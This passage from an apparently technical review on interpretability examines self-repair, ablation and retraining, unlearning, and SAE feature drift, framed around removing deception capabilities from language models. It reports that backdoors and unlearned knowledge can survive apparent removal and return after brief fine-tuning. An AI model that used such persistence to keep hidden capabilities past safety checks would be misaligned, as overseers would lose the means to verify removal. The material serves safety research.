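The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models from six families, the researchers first ablated four heads that help continue repeated sequences, then ten more that their method had selected. In every model, this did more damage than ablating ten random heads. But in three of the eight, ablating ten heads chosen only by their effect in the normal run did even more damage. In a separate test on four mechanisms in GPT-2-small, the correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11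 of 12 cases. The main experiments all used attention heads, and nobody has yet shown that SAE features back each other up in the same way.

A search of this kind can also find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that represent whether something is alive. It reports that repeating the search after removing each circuit turned up no strong, compact backup. It also notes that a backup spread over many more connections could have escaped the search.

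### Does anything switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated primary component were already responding to it in the normal run, and that ablation just changes what they respond to. On this account, the natural description of these results, that backups wake up when the primary components fail, is usually wrong.

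The trouble is that an ordinary ablation gives only two measurements, one with the primary component on and one with it off. Suppose a later component contributes 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Either of these patterns would fit:

| Strength of the primary component's signal | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later component switches on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
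| The later component responds in proportion | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

Telling them apart requires the columns in between. Ahmad and colleagues obtained these in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

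m − λ(a′ − a)/2, where m = (a + a′)/2

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, as if the model were reading the opposite statement.

They then measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

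contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes at the midpoint, and γ is the slope of its response to the core. When γ is negative, the component opposes the core's signal, so its contribution rises as that signal weakens. In the table above, the proportional component has own = 4 and γ = −3. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also explained 65–91% of the variance in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model.

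Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2-small's name task. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues report consistent results for the same task. When they scaled down the primary heads in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup head rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

This is good evidence against one sudden switch, but it isn't conclusive, because the results are averages over many prompts. A component that switched on at a different point for each prompt could also produce a fairly straight average. The two papers' results also seem to conflict on one backup, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the three primaries. Ahmad and colleagues found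 no reliable response in that head when they varied two of the primaries. The interventions and measures differ, so both results could be right. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may be inactive until an ablation, and they certify their law only for doses between −1 and 1.

In the saturating example, the remaining features neither switch on nor respond, and they contribute 8 throughout. Yet if researchers turn the old features down from 10 to 0 in four equal steps, the drop in output from ablating the remaining ones rises from 0 to 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 8. This happens only because the total falls relative to the ceiling. A nearly straight line can therefore appear even when no component responds.

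### What the dose argument changes

The masked score measures how much of the behaviour the network can produce with the old features off. The dose argument doesn't undermine that use, because a masked score of 8 means the same thing whether the other components switched on, responded in proportion or stayed as they were.

Holding earlier removals at zero does limit what researchers can infer about the cause. Suppose the old features contribute 10, a later component responds by subtracting 7, and everything else contributes 5. The live score is 10 − 7 + 5 = 8. With the old features at zero, the later component subtracts nothing and the score is 5. The drop of 3 makes the old features look minor, and the remaining 5 could be mistaken for a backup's contribution, although nothing has taken over their role. Conditional co-ablation would not pick out the opposing component, because ablating it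 has less effect once the old features are off. It would pick out the proportional component in the table, but could not distinguish that component from a switch.

Setting a feature to zero also does more than remove information. Suppose a sparse feature has an activation of 4 on a deceptive statement and 0 on its truthful partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the feature to zero on the deceptive statement is a dose of −1. The rest of the network then receives the value that normally goes with a truthful statement, which pushes it in the opposite direction. By the straight-line law, any component that opposes the feature shifts twice as far as it would at the midpoint. People who want to remove deception may want exactly this value, but part of a high masked score could come from the push.

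### One run is not retraining

None of this evidence shows that training moves a function from one set of features to another. Self-repair happens within a single run, using abilities the network already has. Gong and colleagues kept all weights frozen, and the other self-repair experiments also intervened on trained models. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that opposing components might help explain why models relearn behaviour that researchers have tried to remove, but they present this as a conjecture, without evidence.

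Kapelko cites the Hydra effect to support the idea that networks are capable of "functional regeneration", the paper's term for recovery during training. But self-repair like the Hydra effect would appear immediately after an ablation, before any training. In Kapelko's experiment, the score fell sharply after the ablation and recovered only once training began, so self-repair is unlikely to explain the recovery. The case for the mask therefore depends on redundancy, which can hide a feature's importance whether or not training returned a function to the features removed earlier.

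## The case for scoring the network as it runs

People who use a network run it without the masks that researchers apply while scoring it. If retraining has restored a function to components ablated in earlier rounds, a masked score leaves out their contribution and can understate what the network can do. This is a serious fault for a safety claim, because a developer about to release a model needs to know whether the released version can deceive people. The developer could build the masks into the released network, but anyone with a copy of the weights could remove them.

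### What zeroing leaves out

Suppose the capability is a simple sum, and that after some rounds of ablation and retraining the old features contribute 7 and the remaining features 3. Then

live score = 7 + 3 = 10

masked score = 0 + 3 = 3

remaining-feature score = 3

Kapelko zeroed the old features because a score that ignored them was misleadingly low. In this example, zeroing them gives the same score as ignoring them, 3, and the returned function shows up only in the gap of 7 between the live and masked scores. In the saturating example, by contrast, the masked score of 8 shows an ability that the live score does not, while the gap of 2 badly understates what the old features can do, since they could supply all 10.

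A masked score can also fall just because the list of earlier removals gets longer. Suppose four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, researchers ablate one per round, and retraining fully restores each one.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Masked score | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

After four rounds the masked score is zero, yet every feature contributes exactly what it did at the start.

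### Feature scores need a behavioural test

Running the network without masks doesn't help if the score measures which features are present rather than what the network does. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that features can be fully present in a model without affecting anything it does. From any model, they construct a second one that gives the same output on every input but whose hidden layer also holds all the features of some other model, connected to the output by zero weights. A score based on those features would be high, although no prompt could bring out the behaviour they produce in the other model. A behavioural test would show that this behaviour is absent for now.

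The same construction exposes a weakness in behavioural tests. The two models behave identically on every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But the second may need very little training to use its extra features, because only some zero weights have to change.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. They planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger, then projected out the directions that separated triggered images from clean ones at a single layer. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 1.5–7.8%. But when they edited the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 triggered images brought the rate back to 76–100%. After the same step, attacks on a classifier that had never had the backdoor succeeded only 1–2% of the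 time, so the edited classifier must have kept most of what it needed for the backdoor to work.

Trying harder to elicit the behaviour doesn't always solve the problem. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives an example from unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers made the language model Yi-6B forget some of its training data, then tried to get the knowledge back. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed, but fine-tuning on the forgotten data worked.

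Forgotten material sometimes returns even when the later training doesn't include it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise several logical patterns, erased one pattern, and fine-tuned the networks on the others. When they erased the pattern by subtracting the weight changes associated with it, it came back within 60 epochs in 83% of runs. When they used gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted pattern, it came back in 46%.

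These networks are small enough for researchers to read the patterns from the weights. During recovery, the weights moved almost entirely back along the line on which the erasure had shifted them. Masking those weights during scoring would have hidden the recovery. The exception was a third method, which trained a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the unwanted pattern. The new network relearned that pattern only when fine-tuned on it alone.

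### Feature mismatch and relearning

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, November 2026) examines whether a model's features predict what later training will bring back. It compares unlearned image classifiers with classifiers trained without the unwanted data.

Their theory covers a model whose last layer, called the head, multiplies an internal representation φ(x) by a set of weights. One training step on example xᵢ changes the output for another example xⱼ by

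−ηg φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the output. Two models can therefore agree on every example before the step and disagree after it, if their representations have different inner products.

For instance, suppose two models have heads whose weights are all zero, so both models output 0 for two false statements, xᵢ and xⱼ. An immediate test therefore cannot distinguish the models. The first model represents xᵢ as (1, 0) and xⱼ as (0, 1). The second represents both as (1, 0), because it has one feature for false statements in general. A training step on xᵢ with −ηg = 1 changes each head to (1, 0). The first model now outputs 1 for xᵢ and still 0 for xⱼ, while the second outputs 1 for both.

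For the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used ViT-Tiny, a small image model, and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They removed 20 classes, a fifth of the training data, using eight unlearning methods with 20 runs each. As features they took the main directions of variation in each model's final representation, grouped by how similarly they responded across runs. For each feature of the retrained models, they looked for the closest match in the unlearned ones and gave it a penalty d between 0 (a good match) and 1 (no match at all). If w is a feature's strength, then

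feature discrepancy = √(Σ w²d² / Σ w²)

With two features of strengths 3 and 1, a model has a discrepancy of √(1/10), or about 0.32, if it lacks only the weaker feature, and √(9/10), or about 0.95, if it lacks only the stronger one.

Dolgova and colleagues then froze each representation, trained a new head on the retained data plus half of the forgotten examples, and measured accuracy on all the forgotten examples. For this test they used a two-way discrepancy, which also counts features that the unlearned models had and the retrained ones lacked. Apart from one method that had barely changed the original features, models with a larger discrepancy ended up further from the retrained models' accuracy, some above it and some below. They show this in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is hard to judge.

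Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal large feature discrepancies or large gaps after relearning. A method called representation unlearning came closest to the retrained models on these tests, with an average gap of 1.0 percentage point across retained, forgotten and test images. But it had the largest feature discrepancy on the forgotten images and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

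Influence unlearning, which barely changed the features, shows the problem even more clearly. With its own head, the model still recognised 100% of the forgotten images. With a new head trained only on the retained data, it recognised none, the same as the retrained models. The new head's training data had no examples of the missing classes, so it couldn't predict them whatever the representation contained. Further training can only reveal a function if using that function helps the model fit the training data.

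The mismatch also affected other abilities. When the researchers trained new heads to identify flowers, the retrained models reached 90.29% accuracy. The method that lacked the most of the retrained models' features, with a one-way discrepancy of 0.160, reached 75.46%. Across the eight methods, accuracy fell as the discrepancy rose, with one exception.

| Model | Feature discrepancy on flower images | Accuracy on flowers |
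|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Dolgova and colleagues went beyond correlation by editing the representations. For SalUn, adding the missing features and removing the unmatched ones brought relearning closer to that of the retrained models. Removing the same features but adding random ones helped less. This is fairly good evidence that the features themselves matter. But it comes from image classifiers and unlearning methods, and the relearning test trained only the head. It therefore supports testing a network after further training, but doesn't show what happens in repeated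 feature ablation.

### Remove and retrain

Researchers have known for years that retraining can overturn a conclusion drawn from removal alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) examines methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. The usual check was to blank out the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues also blanked them out in the training images and trained new classifiers from scratch, a procedure they named remove and retrain.

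On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier's normal accuracy was 76.68%. Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels reduced it to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from testing the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on. Three popular methods for ranking pixels by importance seemed to work without retraining, but were no better than a random ranking once the classifier was retrained.

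A masked score also involves removal without retraining, so part of any fall in it could come from the network being in an unfamiliar state. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) gives an example from networks that label genetic sequences. Removing certain blocks from a trained network made them look 8.3 times as important as training a network without them did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as important on real human data. The blocks contained normalization layers that carried information along the whole sequence, and removing the blocks cut off that information too.

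Remove and retrain, however, keeps the pixels blank throughout, so it measures what a new model can learn without them and isn't a live score. Hooker and colleagues also note that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. A better result after retraining doesn't prove that a ranking is better. Blurring an importance map can't add information about the classifier, but when Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons.

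### What the live score can't settle

Researchers can't tell from a live score which components carry a function. A score of 10 could mean that previously ablated features contribute 7 and the remaining features 3, or that the previously ablated features contribute 0 and the remaining features 10. In the first case, the earlier ablations have largely been undone. In the second, the function has moved to components that nobody has ablated yet. The two cases call for different next steps, and researchers can't choose between them from the live score.

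Adding a relearning test raises the same problem as Kapelko's recovery training, which could have taught the model something new instead of restoring what it had. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that no reliable baseline exists for how quickly a model should relearn. They therefore retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Since the retraining hadn't taught them the tested facts, most of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

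They add that this approach doesn't suit general capabilities such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. Deception as Kapelko defined it has the same problem, since training on some false statements could teach a model to produce different ones.

Another approach compares relearning with first-time learning. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and then trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten them. The model relearned them faster than it learned matched facts whose names and answers it had seen, but not the connection between them. In a rougher comparison with entirely new facts, earlier learning saved only about 18% of the training updates. So most of the recovery in a relearning test can be ordinary learning, and a test without such a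 comparison would count all of it as returned function.

The result of a relearning test also depends on the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten information came back after fine-tuning on sentences with the same format as the forgotten ones but about different people or things, and not after fine-tuning on sentences about the same people or things in a different format. If a relearning test fails to restore the information, the researchers may therefore just have picked the wrong data.

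Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing an edited model with several models retrained without the unwanted data, because even the retrained models can score above zero on a test for something they never saw. Such models would be hard to make for deception, because ordinary text is full of false statements and it isn't clear which ones a developer would have to leave out.

The live and masked scores measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Researchers need the live score, preferably from both before and after some further training, to find out whether a model can still deceive people when they use it. They need the masked score to find out how much of the behaviour is possible without the components they have already ablated.

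## Whether function returns to removed components or moves to others

Retraining after an ablation can restore a function to the removed components or rebuild it in others. A short calculation shows why the function can return quickly. Experiments have mostly found that functions move to other components, but their designs made a return to the removed ones hard to detect.

### How a removed component grows back

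Suppose a feature has activation z whenever a concept is present, and contributes y = wz to the output, where w is its outgoing weight. Researchers ablate the feature by setting w to zero, then train the network towards an output of 1 with the loss

L = ½(y − 1)²

The gradient with respect to w is (y − 1)z, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight to

w + η(1 − y)z

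If z = 2, w = 0 and η = 0.1, the first step raises w to 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, so the output is 0.4. The remaining error is 0.6, so the second step adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12 to w, and the output rises to 0.64. Recovery is fast because the ablation didn't change z, so the feature still detects the concept and only its connection to the output has to be restored.

A fresh unit that responds weakly to the concept, with z = 0.5, has a weight of 0.05 after one step and an output of 0.025, a sixteenth of the old feature's 0.4. Activation affects both the size of the step and how much output the new weight produces, so the output after one step is proportional to z². Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηz², which is 0.6 for the old feature and 0.975 for the fresh unit. The old feature takes 5 steps to pass 90% of the target, and the fresh unit takes 91.

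If both train together, their contributions grow in the ratio of their squared activations, 4 to 0.25, and the old feature ends up supplying 94% of the output. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the split. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. The two weights then grow at the same pace, so the contributions are in the ratio of the activations themselves, 2 to 0.5, and the old feature supplies 80%.

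A real network has many fresh units, and together they can outweigh one old feature:

| Old feature's share of the recovered output | Alongside 1 fresh unit | Alongside 100 fresh units |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 94% | 14% |
| Adam | 80% | 4% |

(With 100 fresh units, gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.1 to converge, but this doesn't affect the shares.) An old feature that still detects the concept therefore regains function faster than any other single component, but most of the function may still move to other components.

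Fresh units can also be at a disadvantage because they receive weaker gradients. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) switched on dormant units in an image classifier partway through training. The new units were soon about as active as the established ones, but they received much weaker gradients throughout the training that followed. Weak gradients slow a new unit in learning what to detect, while an old feature with intact incoming weights has already learned this. Lillo and Cheney also found that new units were most useful when they had enough time to integrate, so a short recovery phase probably favours old features more than a long one does.

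### What prevents regrowth

Keeping a mask on throughout training completely prevents regrowth. *SD²* (2025), which fine-tunes pruned language models, sets the gradients of pruned weights to zero at every step and keeps them out of the optimizer's running totals, because many optimizers keep moving a weight for a while in response to earlier gradients. Freezing the zeroed outgoing weights also prevents regrowth.

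Without a mask or freezing, regrowth depends on which weights the researchers set to zero. Write a unit's contribution as vσ(ux + b), where x is the input, u the incoming weight, b the bias, σ the activation function and v the outgoing weight. Apart from the error at the output, the gradients are

for v: σ(ux + b)

for u: vσ′(ux + b)x

for b: vσ′(ux + b)

A unit that uses GELU, a smoother function common in language models, stays dead when u, b and v are all zero, just as a ReLU unit does. If u and b are zero but v is intact, u and b receive a gradient with GELU, because its slope at zero is ½. They receive none with ReLU, because standard software treats ReLU's slope at exactly zero as zero.

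| Weights set to zero | ReLU unit | GELU unit |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | Can regrow and still detects the concept | Can regrow and still detects the concept |
| Incoming and bias | Stays dead | Can regrow, but has to relearn what to detect |
| Incoming, bias and outgoing | Stays dead | Stays dead |

A feature can also stop activating without being removed. In a small network described in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a suppressed feature stayed below its activation threshold, and restoring one bias from an earlier checkpoint partly recovered it. Restoring the bias didn't work when the network's internal representation could also adapt, so how the feature recovered depended on which parameters could learn.

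### Pruning half of a language model's neurons

The best-known evidence that concepts move comes from Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked every neuron by its saliency, which is how differently it responded to place names and to other words. They set the weights of the most salient half to zero and retrained each model on the same task.

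Performance is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. These are averages over three runs:

| | DistilBERT, most salient half pruned | DistilGPT-2, most salient half pruned | DistilGPT-2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
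| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely after two epochs. Lo and colleagues found that the concept had shifted towards earlier layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons with high saliency for place names, 22.1%. After retraining, that share fell to 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest share, 20.1%. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across most layers.

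They also report that the neurons that took over tended to have related meanings beforehand. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to a mixture of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus".

#### Was it the concept that they removed?

Random pruning cut DistilGPT-2's score by about half, while pruning the neurons ranked as critical cut it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as evidence that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that their ranking missed the neurons DistilGPT-2 needed most, so the model had less to recover after the ranked neurons were pruned.

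They report no random comparison for DistilBERT. Pruning its place-name neurons reduced the F1 score for all names about as much as the score for places, which fell from 0.959 to 0.049 in one run. This looks like general damage from losing half the network.

Some of the recovery could also be ordinary learning. DistilGPT-2 finished well above its starting score, after three epochs of initial training on the task and eight more after pruning. A comparison with an unpruned model given the same extra training would have shown how much of the gain was related to the pruning.

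The evidence on related meanings is mixed too. In DistilGPT-2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had taken over the concept. When Lo and colleagues repeated the DistilBERT experiment with people's names, the last two layers were the most salient after retraining. Yet the average similarity between the old and new meanings of the neurons in those layers was only 0.11 and 0.04, where 1 means identical. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing definite conclusions about this link.

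#### Could the pruned neurons come back?

Lo and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero once, before retraining. They don't mention masking or freezing them, so the weights could normally have regrown. But their appendix suggests that the pruned neurons stayed off. Its diagrams show pruned neurons in black, and one caption describes them as neurons that do not activate.

The saliency scores support this. Each score is a neuron's position in the ranking, scaled so that the top group gets 1, so the average over all neurons is always about 0.5. If the pruned half become inactive and drop to the bottom, the surviving half take the positions from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, even if they have learned nothing. In the experiment with people's names, the average saliency in the last two layers rose from 0.56 and 0.61 to 0.80 and 0.87, and the two layers before them reached 0.76 and 0.80. Averages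 this high would be hard to get if many pruned neurons had returned to high positions. However, much of the apparent rise in saliency may come from how the scores are calculated rather than from learning.

Other parts of the paper suggest otherwise. The abstract describes tracking the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", and the pseudocode measures the change in meaning only for neurons in the pruned set. There seems to be no public code that would settle the question.

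The layer shares could not have shown function returning to the pruned neurons, because Lo and colleagues normalised them over the unpruned neurons in each layer. The shares also seem unstable. For DistilGPT-2 before any pruning, the last layer has 25.8% of the salient neurons in one comparison and 7.0% in another, and Lo and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is about as large as the shift they attribute to pruning and retraining, from 25.8% to 7.8%.

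### Repeated ablation in an image classifier

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran an early experiment with repeated rounds of ablation and retraining. They used VGG-19, an image classifier whose layers consist of filters, each of which detects a pattern anywhere in the image. In each round they set the incoming weights and biases of a random 25% of the filters in one layer to zero, then retrained the network for at least five epochs. They did this separately for the two layers where ablation did the most damage.

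They drew each round's filters from the whole layer, including filters ablated in earlier rounds. A filter therefore has a 75% chance of not being ablated in a given round and a 0.75ⁿ chance of not being ablated in any of n rounds, so the expected share of filters ablated at least once is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. Adding 25% per round would count some filters more than once and wrongly imply that every filter had been ablated after four rounds.

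| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share, 1 − 0.75ⁿ | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 76% | 82% |
| Simple addition, 0.25n | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | – | – |

By the end, Meyes and colleagues had ablated about 80% of the filters in the layer. After each round, most of the recovery came in the first epoch of retraining. Even after the last round, the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among its top five predictions) recovered to within 4 percentage points of the original.

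Meyes and colleagues conclude that the remaining 20% of the filters could represent most of the necessary information. This is true only if the ablated filters stayed off. If they recovered between rounds, the layer never lost more than about a quarter of its filters at a time. The researchers froze the layers before the damaged one but not the damaged layer itself, and they don't mention a mask to keep the ablated filters off.

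The filters probably stayed off. According to Meyes and colleagues, zeroing the weights and biases eliminated all activity in a filter. VGG-19 uses ReLU, so a filter with no activity on any image gets no gradient and can't recover. The uncertainty comes from batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output and adds a trainable constant. If the researchers left a positive constant in place, the filter would have sent a steady signal to the next layer and could have regrown its weights.

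Recovered accuracy also fell slightly further below the original with each round. This fits a growing loss of filters better than repeated damage to a quarter of them, although the evidence comes from a single network. The function therefore probably moved to the surviving filters, with some compensation from later layers, which could also adapt.

### Evidence that function can return

In the closest measured case of a return, the damage came from training rather than ablation. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, used GPT-2-small and the same name task as the research on backup heads. They trained the model on sentences that ended in a random name, and the attention heads that normally copy the right name stopped doing so. After they retrained the model on correct sentences, head 9 in layer 9 copied the right name again, more strongly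 than before the damage. The other heads they examined recovered similarly, and the repaired circuit resembled the original. They also found this pattern in a number-comparison task.

These heads could recover more easily than ablated heads could, because a few epochs of bad training change a head's weights without setting them to zero and probably leave much of the original structure intact. The result still shows that retraining can restore a function to the components that had it before.

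Training also tends to build on established components when nothing is damaged. Chhabra and colleagues trained an intact GPT-2-small on the name task. After three epochs, the circuit they identified produced a logit margin of 11.50, and components outside the original circuit accounted for only 2.2 of it. After 100 epochs, those outside components accounted for 0.41 out of 26.65. Roles within the circuit did change, however. One backup head began contributing to the name regularly, and its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8, although the primary heads were intact.

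*Hyperflux* (2025) describes a pruning method with a stage that deliberately regrows pruned weights. In the image classifier ResNet-50, pruned to about 4% of its weights, this stage reactivated many weights with values close to zero. The researchers think that pruning removes small weights and regrowth restores those that help performance most. But they tracked individual weights, and a weight that returns may not serve the same function as before.

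In at least one case, training could have restored a removed weight, but most of the repair used other weights. *Superweight Surgery*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, zeroed a single weight in OLMo-1B, a small open language model, and perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then froze the model and trained a correction to the row of weights that included the zeroed one. After 400 steps, perplexity was 25.2, and the correction had undone about 93% of the increase in loss.

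The correction was nearly three times as large as the entire original row and relied on dozens of entries, so it didn't simply put the missing weight back. Keeping only the 16 largest entries made the model much worse. The experimenter also reports a cosine similarity of only 0.13 between the correction and the original row, but this is weak evidence, because a correction that restored only the missing weight would also have a low similarity if that weight were a small part of the row.

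### Recovery and relocation are different measurements

A recovered score doesn't by itself show that a function has moved, because pruning may have broken something simpler. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that reason step by step before answering. When they increased the share of pruned weights in a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, its accuracy on maths problems it had previously solved fell from 91.7% to 77.8%. Among the answers it finished, accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 93.5%. Most of the additional failures came from reasoning that never ended, and 41.4% of the unfinished attempts at 60% pruning already contained the right answer. A model like this could regain much of its score by learning to stop, without relearning any maths. DistilBERT's recovery within two epochs might likewise have come partly from repairing some general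 fault.

When neurons respond to different things after pruning and retraining, the retraining may be the cause. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) separates the effects of pruning and fine-tuning in vision transformers, a type of image model. Fine-tuning an unpruned model had at least as large an effect as pruning 70% of the weights in 10 of 14 comparisons, on measures that included the behaviour of neurons and SAE features. Lo and colleagues didn't retrain an unpruned model in the same way, so they can't tell how much of the shift towards earlier layers would have happened without pruning.

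Lo's and Meyes's experiments show that networks can recover using surviving components. They don't show that networks are more likely to recover through surviving components than through ablated ones, because the ablated components probably stayed off in both experiments. The case for a return to ablated features rests on the gradient calculation and on Kapelko's one report, which included no data. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ablated a concept's features, left them free to regrow during retraining, and then measured the concept in both the ablated and the surviving features.

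For now, the way researchers ablated a feature is probably the best guide to where its function will go. If they zeroed its outgoing weights or its SAE decoder vector and left those trainable, the feature can still detect the concept, so at least part of the function is likely to return to it. If they also zeroed the incoming weights and bias, or kept a mask on during training, any recovery must come from other components.

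## Whether an old mask still marks the same function after retraining

To calculate a masked score, researchers have to identify the components they ablated in earlier rounds, but retraining may have changed what those components do. An outdated mask can make the score too high or too low. In the earlier example, the old features contribute 7 and the remaining features 3, so an accurate mask gives a score of 3. A mask that blocks only 4 of the old features' 7 gives 6, as if new features had taken over some of the function. A mask that blocks all 7 but also disables a remaining feature worth 2 gives 1.

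Researchers can carry a mask from one round to the next in four ways.

| Kind of mask | What researchers keep | What has to be true of the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| SAE index | The original SAE and a list of feature numbers | Each numbered feature still responds to the same property |
| Stored direction | The decoder vectors of the ablated features | A function that returns uses the same directions |
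| Matched features | The old dictionary, to compare with a newly trained one | Each old feature has a recognisable counterpart in the new dictionary |
| Weight position | A list of individual weights | The weights in those positions still do the same job |

### Index masks and feature drift

After retraining, a frozen SAE still computes feature 17 with the same encoder weights, but its input activations come from a changed network. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system for a language model that learns a series of tasks. It measures each feature's drift, which is the average size of the change in its activation from the original model. If a feature has drifted little, researchers can still use its number to mask it. Large drift is harder to interpret, because the feature may fire more strongly on the same text or may have started responding to something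 else.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much ordinary fine-tuning changes SAE features. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, separately on four tasks, then ran its activations through SAEs that Google had trained on the model before fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the similarities before and after fine-tuning at an early and a late layer of the 26-layer model, using the largest dictionary:

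| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activation vectors barely changed direction, but the features changed a lot, especially in the late layer. This can happen because a few large entries dominate a vector's direction. If an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), its cosine similarity with the original is about 0.98, but a ReLU feature that reads the second entry falls from 1 to 0.

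Chopra's figures combine all the features in the dictionary, so they don't show that any particular feature changed its meaning. Chopra also doesn't report how much the features change when the activations move by the same amount in random directions. Some of the drop may therefore come from SAEs' general sensitivity to small disturbances.

Chopra used 2,000 training examples for three of the tasks and 50 for tool use. Kapelko trained on 5,000 examples in each recovery phase, so the model's features may have drifted further. That would be consistent with the failure of Kapelko's early attempt to block the same indices throughout.

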